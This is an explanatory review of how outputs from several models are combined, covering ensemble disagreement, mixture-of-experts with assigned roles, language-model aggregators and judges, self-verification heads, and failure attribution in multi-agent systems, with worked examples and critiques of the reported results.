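An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that answer the same question. Suppose three models choose between answers A and B, and the probabilities they assign to A are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. The average is 0.40, which favours B, but a majority vote would choose A because two of the three models rate it as more likely. The average favours B because the third model is much more confident than the other two.

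| Probabilities of A | Average | Majority | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.40 | A | 0.21 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | B | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | A | 0 |

The first ensemble has the same average as the second and the same majority as the third, so neither result reveals that its models disagree. The standard deviation does. For three models, its square is

[(p₁ − p₂)² + (p₁ − p₃)² + (p₂ − p₃)²] / 9.

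In this example, the variance is (0 + 0.2025 + 0.2025)/9 = 0.045, and its square root is 0.21. Each term in the sum compares two outputs and is zero only if they are equal. A system could use a large spread as a reason to withhold its answer or run another check. But the spread doesn't show which model is right, and it is zero when all the models make the same mistake.

Some systems use the outputs to set the weights, but still don't compare the outputs with each other. *CERD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts brain disorders from incomplete patient data, after generating substitutes for the missing data. Several branches of the network make separate predictions, and each branch is weighted by its confidence and by whether its input data were measured or generated. The confidence part of the weight is the same for two equally confident branches, whether they favour the same diagnosis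 or opposite ones.

### Experts with assigned roles

The experts in a standard mixture have no assigned roles. In *I2MoE*, Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025) instead trained separate experts for unique, redundant and synergistic information, so that the gate weights would show which kind a prediction relied on. A model with n inputs has n + 2 experts, with one for each input's unique information, one for redundancy and one for synergy. A model with two inputs, such as a film's poster and plot summary, therefore has four.

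Every expert receives all the inputs, including the experts for unique information, so the differences between experts have to come from training. Xin and colleagues run each expert on the real inputs, then again with one input's representation replaced by a random vector. Let y be an expert's output with both real inputs, y₋₁ its output with the first replaced, and y₋₂ its output with the second replaced. The losses for classification are as follows, where d is a distance and m is a fixed margin.

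| Expert | Loss | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to input 1 | max(0, d(y, y₋₂) − d(y, y₋₁) + m) | Output changes more when input 1 is replaced than when input 2 is |
| Unique to input 2 | max(0, d(y, y₋₁) − d(y, y₋₂) + m) | The reverse |
| Synergy | ½[cos(y, y₋₁) + cos(y, y₋₂)] | Output changes when either input is replaced |
| Redundancy | 1 − ½[cos(y, y₋₁) + cos(y, y₋₂)] | Output stays the same when either input is replaced |

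For example, if replacing the plot summary moves the poster expert's output by 0.2 and replacing the poster moves it by 0.5, the loss with a margin of 1 is 0.7. If replacing the poster moves it by 1.5 instead, the loss is zero.

The full training loss is

L = L_task + λ · (average of the experts' losses),

where L_task measures the error of the final prediction and λ sets the importance of the roles. In use, the model runs once on the real inputs and adds up the experts' weighted predictions. As in a standard mixture, the gate receives only the input representations.

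An expert can satisfy the synergy loss without synergy in the strict sense. For example, an expert that just adds a clue from the poster to a clue from the plot can change its output when either is replaced, but its interaction term is zero. Xin and colleagues argue that their method approximates the parts of the information decomposition, but their argument relies on losses that measure an expert's distance from the right answer, while the losses they train with only compare an expert's own outputs with each other.

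The method's effect on accuracy varied by dataset. On ADNI, a set of brain scans and other patient data for classifying Alzheimer's disease, adding it to a multimodal transformer raised accuracy from 59.6% to 65.1%. Parameters rose from 1.1 million to 6.7 million, but size alone doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy fell to 58.7% without the role losses. On MIMIC-IV, where the task was to predict whether hospital patients would die within a year, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.8%. On MOSI, a set of video clips for judging sentiment, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 71.9%, but a simpler way of combining the inputs reached 76.6%.

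Xin and colleagues also report how often all the experts made the same prediction and how often the final answer was right. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures. ENRICO is a dataset of app screens to be classified by design type.

| Dataset | Experts disagree | Final answer right when they disagree | Final answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 81% | 60% | 87% |
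| MOSI | 60% | 63% | 85% |
| ENRICO | 98% | 48% | 80% |
| MIMIC-IV | 85% | 75% | 42% |

On ADNI and MOSI, disagreement among the experts is a useful warning that the final answer may be wrong, although the weighted sum doesn't show it. But on MIMIC-IV, the final answer is more likely to be wrong when the experts agree, so a system would have to learn what disagreement means for each task. On ENRICO, the experts agreed on too few screens for a reliable figure.

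### What the gate weights reveal

Xin and colleagues interpret an expert's weight as its importance for one prediction, and the weights across a dataset as a sign of which interactions matter in that dataset. For a cartoon film, the poster expert and the redundancy expert received the highest weights, and their outputs counted towards the genre "animation", while the synergy expert's output counted against it.

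An expert's contribution is its weight multiplied by its output, so the weight alone is a poor measure of influence. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the score, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an output of 3 adds 0.6. The product measures how much an expert contributed, but not whether it used the kind of information it is named for.

These limits matter in medicine, where doctors might rely on the weights to judge a diagnosis. *PathMoE* (Yu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to brain tumours in children and young adults, using 253 tissue slides from 196 patients. The model combines the slide image, the text of the pathology report and a graph of neighbouring cell nuclei. With three inputs, it has five experts.

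They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each tumour type, then averages the scores with equal weight. The table shows the results for four tumour types.

| Inputs | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.762 |
| Image and report | 0.763 |
| Image and cell graph | 0.691 |
| Image, report and cell graph | 0.799 |

The best rival model that used only images scored 0.764. The cell graph lowered the score when added to the image alone, but raised it when the report was also present. On a second dataset with three tumour types and no usable reports, adding the graph to the image raised the score from 0.668 to 0.709. Yu and colleagues didn't report a model that combined all three inputs without the role-based experts, so the gain may come from the additional data rather than from the division into roles.

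They also printed the weights for four cases that the image-only model got wrong and the full model got right. They interpret the cell-graph expert's weights, which ranged from 0.144 to 0.210, as a sign that the graph helped correct the errors. But with five experts, equal weights would be 0.2 each, and all twelve printed weights lie between 0.144 and 0.233. The cell-graph expert also receives the image and the report, so its weight doesn't isolate the graph's contribution. A more direct test would be to replace the graph with another patient's and check whether the diagnosis changes.

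### Whether the experts keep to their roles

In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) tested whether assigning roles to experts makes explanations of a model's predictions more faithful. They used a version of I2MoE that keeps separate features for parts of each input. An explanation ranks these features by importance, and it is faithful if the ranking matches how much the model uses each one.

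Two tests measured how faithful the explanations were. The comprehensiveness test replaced the highest-ranked features with an average feature and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. The sufficiency test kept only the highest-ranked features and measured how much of the score was lost. Both results were compared with those of the same test on random features. A larger gap means a more faithful explanation.

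Kim and colleagues suspected that experts with different roles still learn similar representations. To measure the overlap between experts i and j, they used

CKA = ‖Z_iᵀZ_j‖² / (‖Z_iᵀZ_i‖ · ‖Z_jᵀZ_j‖),

where each row of Z is an expert's internal state for one example, after subtracting the average state, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If each state were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two experts. On ENRICO, the average overlap was 0.48. Adding CKA to the training loss lowered it to 0.05, with little change in performance on the task.

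| Training on ENRICO | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither role losses nor overlap penalty | 16.45 | 13.50 |
| Role losses only | 13.21 | 8.76 |
| Overlap penalty only | 17.53 | 10.01 |
| Both | 29.05 | 16.17 |

The role losses alone didn't make the explanations more faithful, and both gaps were smaller than without them. The combination did best, but its results varied widely across three training runs, with standard deviations of 11.44 and 10.44. Kim and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength by how much it improved comprehensiveness on validation data, which gave models with the penalty an advantage over those without it.

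Less overlap also didn't always mean more faithfulness. On a set of film posters and plots, one type of penalty reduced the overlap to 0.002 and gave a comprehensiveness gap of 24.79. Another left the overlap at 0.095 but gave a larger gap of 27.06.

In a second, more direct test of the roles, Kim and colleagues generated data in which the label depended on a known kind of information, then measured the average gate weight of the matching expert. With four experts, equal weights would be 25% each.

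| Information that determines the label | Role losses only | With overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the first input | 30.7% | 41.6% |
| Unique to the second input | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| Redundant | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| Synergistic | 16.1% | 27.0% |

Without the penalty, the weights hardly depended on the kind of information. When the data were built so that the label required both inputs together, the synergy expert received less than an equal share of the weight. Someone who read the weights as Xin and colleagues suggest would wrongly conclude that synergy mattered little. The other experts also receive both inputs, so they may have learned the interaction too. The penalty helped, but the synergy expert still received barely more than a quarter of the weight.

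### When several outputs give something new

Several copies of one model can sometimes produce an output that a single copy can't, even if their outputs are added without being compared. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, worked out when this is possible. In their theory, an output is a list of non-negative numbers, such as how much a reading list covers each of several topics. Each copy produces the output that scores highest on its prompt, within a fixed budget. The designer faces two limits. Prompts can reward only broad features of the output, and the model can't produce every combination of contents.

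Suppose a list can cover complexity theory, macroeconomics and mechanism design, which belongs to both computer science and economics. The designer wants a list that is half complexity theory and half macroeconomics, or (½, ½, 0), but can ask only for "computer science theory" and "economics". Each unit of the first two topics adds 1 to its own field, while a unit of mechanism design adds 0.6 to both. The desired list scores 0.5 in each field, but a list with only mechanism design scores 0.6 in each, so no prompt that rewards these fields will produce the desired list. If the designer instead asks one copy for computer science theory and another for economics, they return (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which average to (½, ½, 0).

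Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that there are only two situations in which aggregation can yield an output that no single prompt could. In the first, the combined output breaks a limit on what the model can produce, which is always sufficient. In the second, the combined output must differ from each individual output by containing something that the individual output lacks, by moving away from a capability limit that the individual output had reached, or both.

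The second condition is necessary but not sufficient. A prompt fails to produce an output when the model can trade that output for one that scores better. In the example, the model can give up both complexity theory and macroeconomics for mechanism design. It can't make the same trade from (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), because each lacks one of the two topics. Aggregation helps only if a single such trade is possible from the combined output but impossible, by a minimum margin, from every individual output. Even then, the theorem guarantees a benefit only for some set of features that prompts can reward, which may not be the set a designer faces.

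The method of aggregation also matters. Suppose a model can't produce useful content without an equal amount of error, which can be of either of two types. If we list the amounts of the two types of error, then the amount of useful content, two prompts might give (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Taking the smaller number in each position gives (0, 0, 1), an error-free output that no single copy of the model could produce. A weighted sum can't do this, because it always keeps at least as much error as useful content. But if the model has no such capability limits, taking the minimum never adds anything, while a sum can still overcome the limits of prompts, as it did with the reading list. Unlike the minimum, a sum doesn't compare the outputs position by position, so aggregation can be useful without a comparison.

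Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried the reading-list example with GPT-4o-mini, which also judged the topic of each title. In the union of the two lists, 43% of titles were about complexity theory and 47% about macroeconomics. The closest result from a single prompt using the two broad fields was 74% and 0%. But a single copy reached 52% and 51%, with some titles counting towards both, when the prompt could name complexity theory and macroeconomics directly, so combining the lists made up for a restriction on the prompts rather than a limit of the model.

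## Several language models and one that decides

A majority vote counts answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. Many systems instead pass the answers from several language models to another language model, the aggregator, which reads them all and produces the final answer. Researchers usually call a language model in such a system an agent if it has its own role or tools, such as searching the web or running code.

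These components exchange text, so a developer can read every message. But the messages show only what the aggregator received and wrote. If it compares two answers, it does so in its layers, where the comparison is as hard to find as one between a picture and a question. It may also decide without comparing the answers, by solving the problem itself and returning its own result, rating each answer separately, or repeating the most common one.

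### Aggregating is a separate skill

In *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a system from fifteen open models with 20 to 72 billion parameters each. For each question, the system picks the seven models that did best on similar questions. It then combines their answers into eight prompts for the aggregator. Each prompt leaves out one answer, and answers from weaker models are more likely to be left out.

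A formula then chooses among the eight drafts. Draft i scores

S_i = (1/8) Σ_j cos(e_i, e_j) + 1 − PPL_i,

where e_i is a vector that represents the draft's content. PPL_i, the draft's perplexity, is 1 if a language model finds the wording entirely predictable and higher if it doesn't. The cosine term compares the drafts explicitly, much as CLIP compares an image with a caption. It favours the draft that most resembles the others, so it can't help when most of them contain the same mistake.

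A model that is worse at answering questions can be a better aggregator. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Qwen3-32B scored 77.8% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 69.9% when each worked alone. When Tang and colleagues tried both as aggregators, Llama did about 4 points better.

The researchers tested six models as the aggregator and found that the good ones tended to be good at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests this, Llama scored 90.0% and Qwen3-32B scored 83.7%. Six models is a small sample, and a length limit could also explain the results. Qwen3-32B writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the experiments cut off output after 8,192 tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to 32,768, they switched to a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, as the aggregator for programming tasks because it did better.

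A model that reads and combines the answers also doesn't always do better than a majority vote. On MMLU-Pro, a majority vote among all fifteen models scored 80.9%, while Llama scored 79.6% when it aggregated answers from the same fifteen. The full system, which selects models and drafts, reached 82.0%.

### Right answers in the minority

An aggregator can help most when the right answer is present but has few votes. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, measured how often this happens on 220 competition maths problems. They formed groups of three from four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and aimed for three solutions from each model. On average, at least one solution was right in 83.6% of cases, but a majority vote chose the right answer in 72.2%.

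The method first removes cues unrelated to the reasoning. It keeps one solution for each distinct answer, so a popular answer no longer appears more often, and a language model rewrites every solution in the same plain style. The three models that produced the solutions then act as judges, and each chooses an answer. If they disagree, each judge has to choose again under pressure, with the answer it chose shown once and the strongest rival shown twice, each time with a different solution.

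Under this pressure, the judges dropped 59.8% of their wrong choices but only 19.1% of their right ones. The method uses this difference to choose the final answer. An answer wins if at least one judge chose it both times and more than half chose it the second time. Suppose two judges first choose 12 and the third chooses 15. If the first two switch to 15 under pressure and the third keeps its answer, the final answer is 15, although 12 had the majority at first. When no answer meets both conditions, the method counts the judges' votes instead.

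The method gave the right answer in 53.6% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong and in 98.4% of the cases where the vote was right. Applying these rates to the averages above gives an accuracy of about 77%, within the 74.2% to 78.3% reported for the four groups. The evidence is limited to maths, where it is easy to tell whether two answers match, and to fairly small models.

Surviving the pressure is only a modest sign that a choice is right. When the judges disagreed, 46.9% of the surviving choices were right, compared with 30.3% of all initial choices.

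A control experiment shows that repetition alone can sway a judge. When the rival's second solution was an exact copy of the first, the judges dropped 18.9% of their right choices and 56.2% of their wrong ones, compared with 11.7% and 44.2% when they only saw the same prompt again. A system that gives an aggregator every answer, including duplicates, may therefore get something close to a vote.

It is less clear whether the judges compare the solutions with each other. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues also tested a method in which the same models approve or reject each candidate and the one with the most approvals wins, so no model has to compare candidates. This method recovered 40.0% of the answers that the earlier vote had missed and kept 89.1% of those it had got right. Choosing from a list worked better, but the list method also included the rewriting and the second round, so the gap may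 not come from comparison.

### Checking an answer against a target

Researchers can more easily study what happens inside a judge when it has something definite to check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries one calculation after another, labeling each "not 28" until it finds 40 × 14 / 20, which it labels "this works".

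The researchers looked for attention heads that attend to the target when the model has just reached it. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target's position in the prompt. They then silenced these heads in 300 cases where the model had originally recognised its correct solution. The model almost always labelled the solution as wrong and went on searching. Silencing only three heads, all in layer 17 of 36, had the same effect in nearly every case.

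The heads act partly through the feed-forward layers. In the second half of the network, Lee, Sun and colleagues found units that push the output towards words such as "success" and "correct" when a solution is right. Silencing the three heads reduced the activity of most of these units to about zero or below. Silencing the units made the model less certain of a right solution, but on average "this" remained its most probable next word. The heads must therefore also affect the verdict in other ways.

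As with a picture and a word, the comparison could happen in the attention or in a later layer. The heads could attend to the target only when it matches the result the model has just calculated, or they could always attend to it and a later layer could compare it with the result. The researchers say the heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, which suggests that the comparison happens in the attention. But they selected the heads using only correct solutions, where the result matches the target. If the heads make the comparison, their attention to the target 28 should be much weaker when the model has just calculated 34.

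Other settings of the search found different small sets of heads that also stopped the check, so the three heads are not the whole mechanism. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, even silencing 351 heads mostly had only a partial effect. The model labelled the right solution as wrong, then corrected itself.

An aggregator might use similar heads to compare candidates with a reference answer in its prompt, or to detect that two candidates end with the same number. The experiment doesn't show this, because the model checked only its own calculations. Matching is also often not enough to judge other models' answers. If one solution ends with 12 and another with 15, and the prompt contains no reference answer, matching can reveal that they disagree but not which is right. Lee, Sun and colleagues speculate that a model represents its verdict in a similar way when it has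 to rely on general knowledge, but they did not test this.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a system of agents gives a wrong answer, finding which agent caused the failure and at which step is called failure attribution. A person or a language model can read the transcript and judge where the run went wrong. Developers can also replay the run with one step changed and see whether the system succeeds. This is patching applied to messages instead of internal states. Statistical attribution instead counts how often each component behaves abnormally across many failures.

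*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. This step can come after the first mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, the checker is the responsible agent.

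The table shows how often a language model identified the agent and the step correctly. The model had access to the right answer to the original task in all three conditions.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |
| Reading the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Reading the full record, then replaying | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The full record also contains each agent's input and the system's configuration. Including them nearly doubled the accuracy for steps. If the record contains only outputs, an agent that copies a wrong number from its input can look exactly like one that made the number up.

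Replaying helped much less, adding about six correct steps among the 220 failures. It tested only candidates the model had already proposed after reading, so it was unlikely to find a step the model had overlooked. Some apparent errors may also come from the labels. Before the experts discussed uncertain cases, their agreement on the step was 0.64 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

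The statistical method in Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), *SETA*, needs no right answers. It runs a system on an input and on a disturbed version of it, such as a photo with added fog, and checks whether each component's output stays consistent. A run counts as a failure if at least one component deviates too much. A component's failure contribution is

FC_i = (number of failures in which component i deviates) / (number of failures).

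A component's share of the blame is its contribution divided by the sum of all the contributions. If an object detector deviates in 80 of 100 failures and a sign classifier in 40, their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares are two thirds and one third.

These numbers are correlations, as Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge. The classifier may have deviated only because the detector passed it the wrong part of the photo. The published shares also don't fit the formula, under which they should add up to at most 1. For changes in brightness, three components of a railway inspection system have shares of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20, which add up to 1.05. The tests covered image and text recognition but no language-model agents. A consistency check for such agents would be harder to write because their answers can change in wording without changing in meaning.

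### Whether models encode the faulty step without naming it

A language model that names the wrong step may not have detected the error, or may have detected it but failed to report it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tried to distinguish these cases using Who&When, an older benchmark that records only the agents' outputs. They ran each transcript through an open model, saved the model's internal state at the end of every step, and trained a linear probe to separate faulty steps from the rest. For a new transcript, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

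They also tried to improve the models' answers with a method called grafting. Using labelled examples, they found the attention heads that, at the final position, most often gave the faulty step more attention than any other step. On a new transcript, they take a vote among these heads to pick a step. They then change the output of other heads, which normally help to write the answer, by adding a direction that favours the chosen step's number.

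The table shows how often each method found the right step in the shorter transcripts, which have nine steps on average. For the open models, the prompting column gives the best result from three prompting methods.

| Model | Prompting | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
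| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | – | – |

Probing and grafting identified the failed step more often than prompting did in all seven open models, including the three not shown. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode which step failed but don't report it in their answers.

The evidence doesn't fully support this. In these models, the state at the end of a step can contain information only from the transcript so far, so the probe scores each step without using anything that comes later. The researchers then compare the steps outside the model by picking the highest score. A model might represent several steps as suspicious without singling out one of them.

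The probes may also have learned where in a transcript failures usually occur. The researchers don't report how well a classifier would do given only a step's position. The heads used for grafting may have the same problem, since a head that always attends to early steps would often be right if most failures started early. Grafting supplies the answer from outside the model's usual path, so its success shows that the heads' vote is informative, but not that the model had computed the same answer.

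The samples are also small. The percentages imply about 63 shorter transcripts and 28 longer ones, which have 29 steps on average. On the longer ones, the probes found 5 to 8 faulty steps, and the best prompts found 1 to 5. Some failures in this benchmark may be impossible to trace. Chen and colleagues judged that the outputs alone are not enough for a reliable attribution in at least 21% of its cases.

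With prompting alone, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the stronger models, found 39.3% of the faulty steps in the longer transcripts, more than any probe on a small model found. The researchers could not probe the closed models' internal states, so it is unclear whether these models also encode more than their answers show.

### Two errors that have to be corrected together

TraceElephant and Who&When mark one decisive step for each failure, but some failures result from two mistakes. Suppose one agent looks up the price of a ticket and reports 12 dollars instead of 10. Another counts the travellers and reports 3 instead of 4. A third agent multiplies the numbers and answers 36 dollars, when the right answer is 40. Correcting only the price gives 30 dollars and correcting only the count gives 48, so the system succeeds only if both are corrected.

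If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the run scores 0 with no correction, 0 with either correction alone, and 1 with both. Replaying the run with only one step changed gives neither correction any credit, because neither turns failure into success on its own. The interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The table compares this case with two others.

| No correction | Price corrected | Count corrected | Both corrected | Single-step replay blames | Interaction term |
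|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Price agent | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Neither | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both | −1 |

The last row describes a system in which either correction is enough. This could happen if two agents searched for the same document and both missed it.

Single-step replay fails in the ticket example even with a graded score. The original answer is 4 dollars too low, but correcting only the price makes it 10 dollars too low, and correcting only the count makes it 8 dollars too high. Each correction moves the answer further from the correct one, so replay would make both look harmful.

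*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers joint causes in its definition of the decisive error. If no single correction would make the run succeed, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. When success is all or nothing, correcting any one error alone doesn't reduce the failure in such a run, so the errors tie.

Their procedure may break the tie merely by the order in which the agents acted. It corrects every step up to a chosen point, leaves the later steps unchanged, and has a language model estimate the outcome instead of replaying the run. If the price comes before the count, correcting the steps up to the price leaves the answer wrong, and the answer becomes right only when the count is corrected too. That success would be evidence for blaming the count agent, which acted later. If the agents had worked in the opposite order, the same errors would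 shift the blame to the price agent.

By contrast, the definition in TraceElephant would probably select the earlier agent, because once that agent has reported the wrong price, the failure is inevitable unless another agent has the job of checking prices.

Dividing the blame equally seems fairer, but it doesn't distinguish failures that need both corrections from failures that either correction would fix. One way to divide it equally is the Shapley value, which averages each correction's effect over both possible orders. In the ticket example, a correction adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each agent gets one half. Each agent also gets one half when either correction alone would be enough. SETA has the same limitation, because two components that deviate in every failure receive equal shares in both cases. The developer needs the interaction term to know whether to fix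 both agents or just one.

Measuring that term requires replaying the run with two steps changed at once. A transcript with 29 steps has 406 pairs, so it makes sense to read the transcript first and pick a few suspect steps. A replay that corrects only one error also has to keep the other in place. Otherwise, the second agent might recount the travellers correctly after seeing the corrected price, and the run would no longer show the effect of correcting the price alone.

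Language models also give different answers from one run to the next, so each of the four outcomes is a success rate. With 25 runs per condition and success rates near one half, the interaction term has a standard error of 0.2. This is small enough to detect a term of 1, but detecting weaker joint causes would require many more runs.
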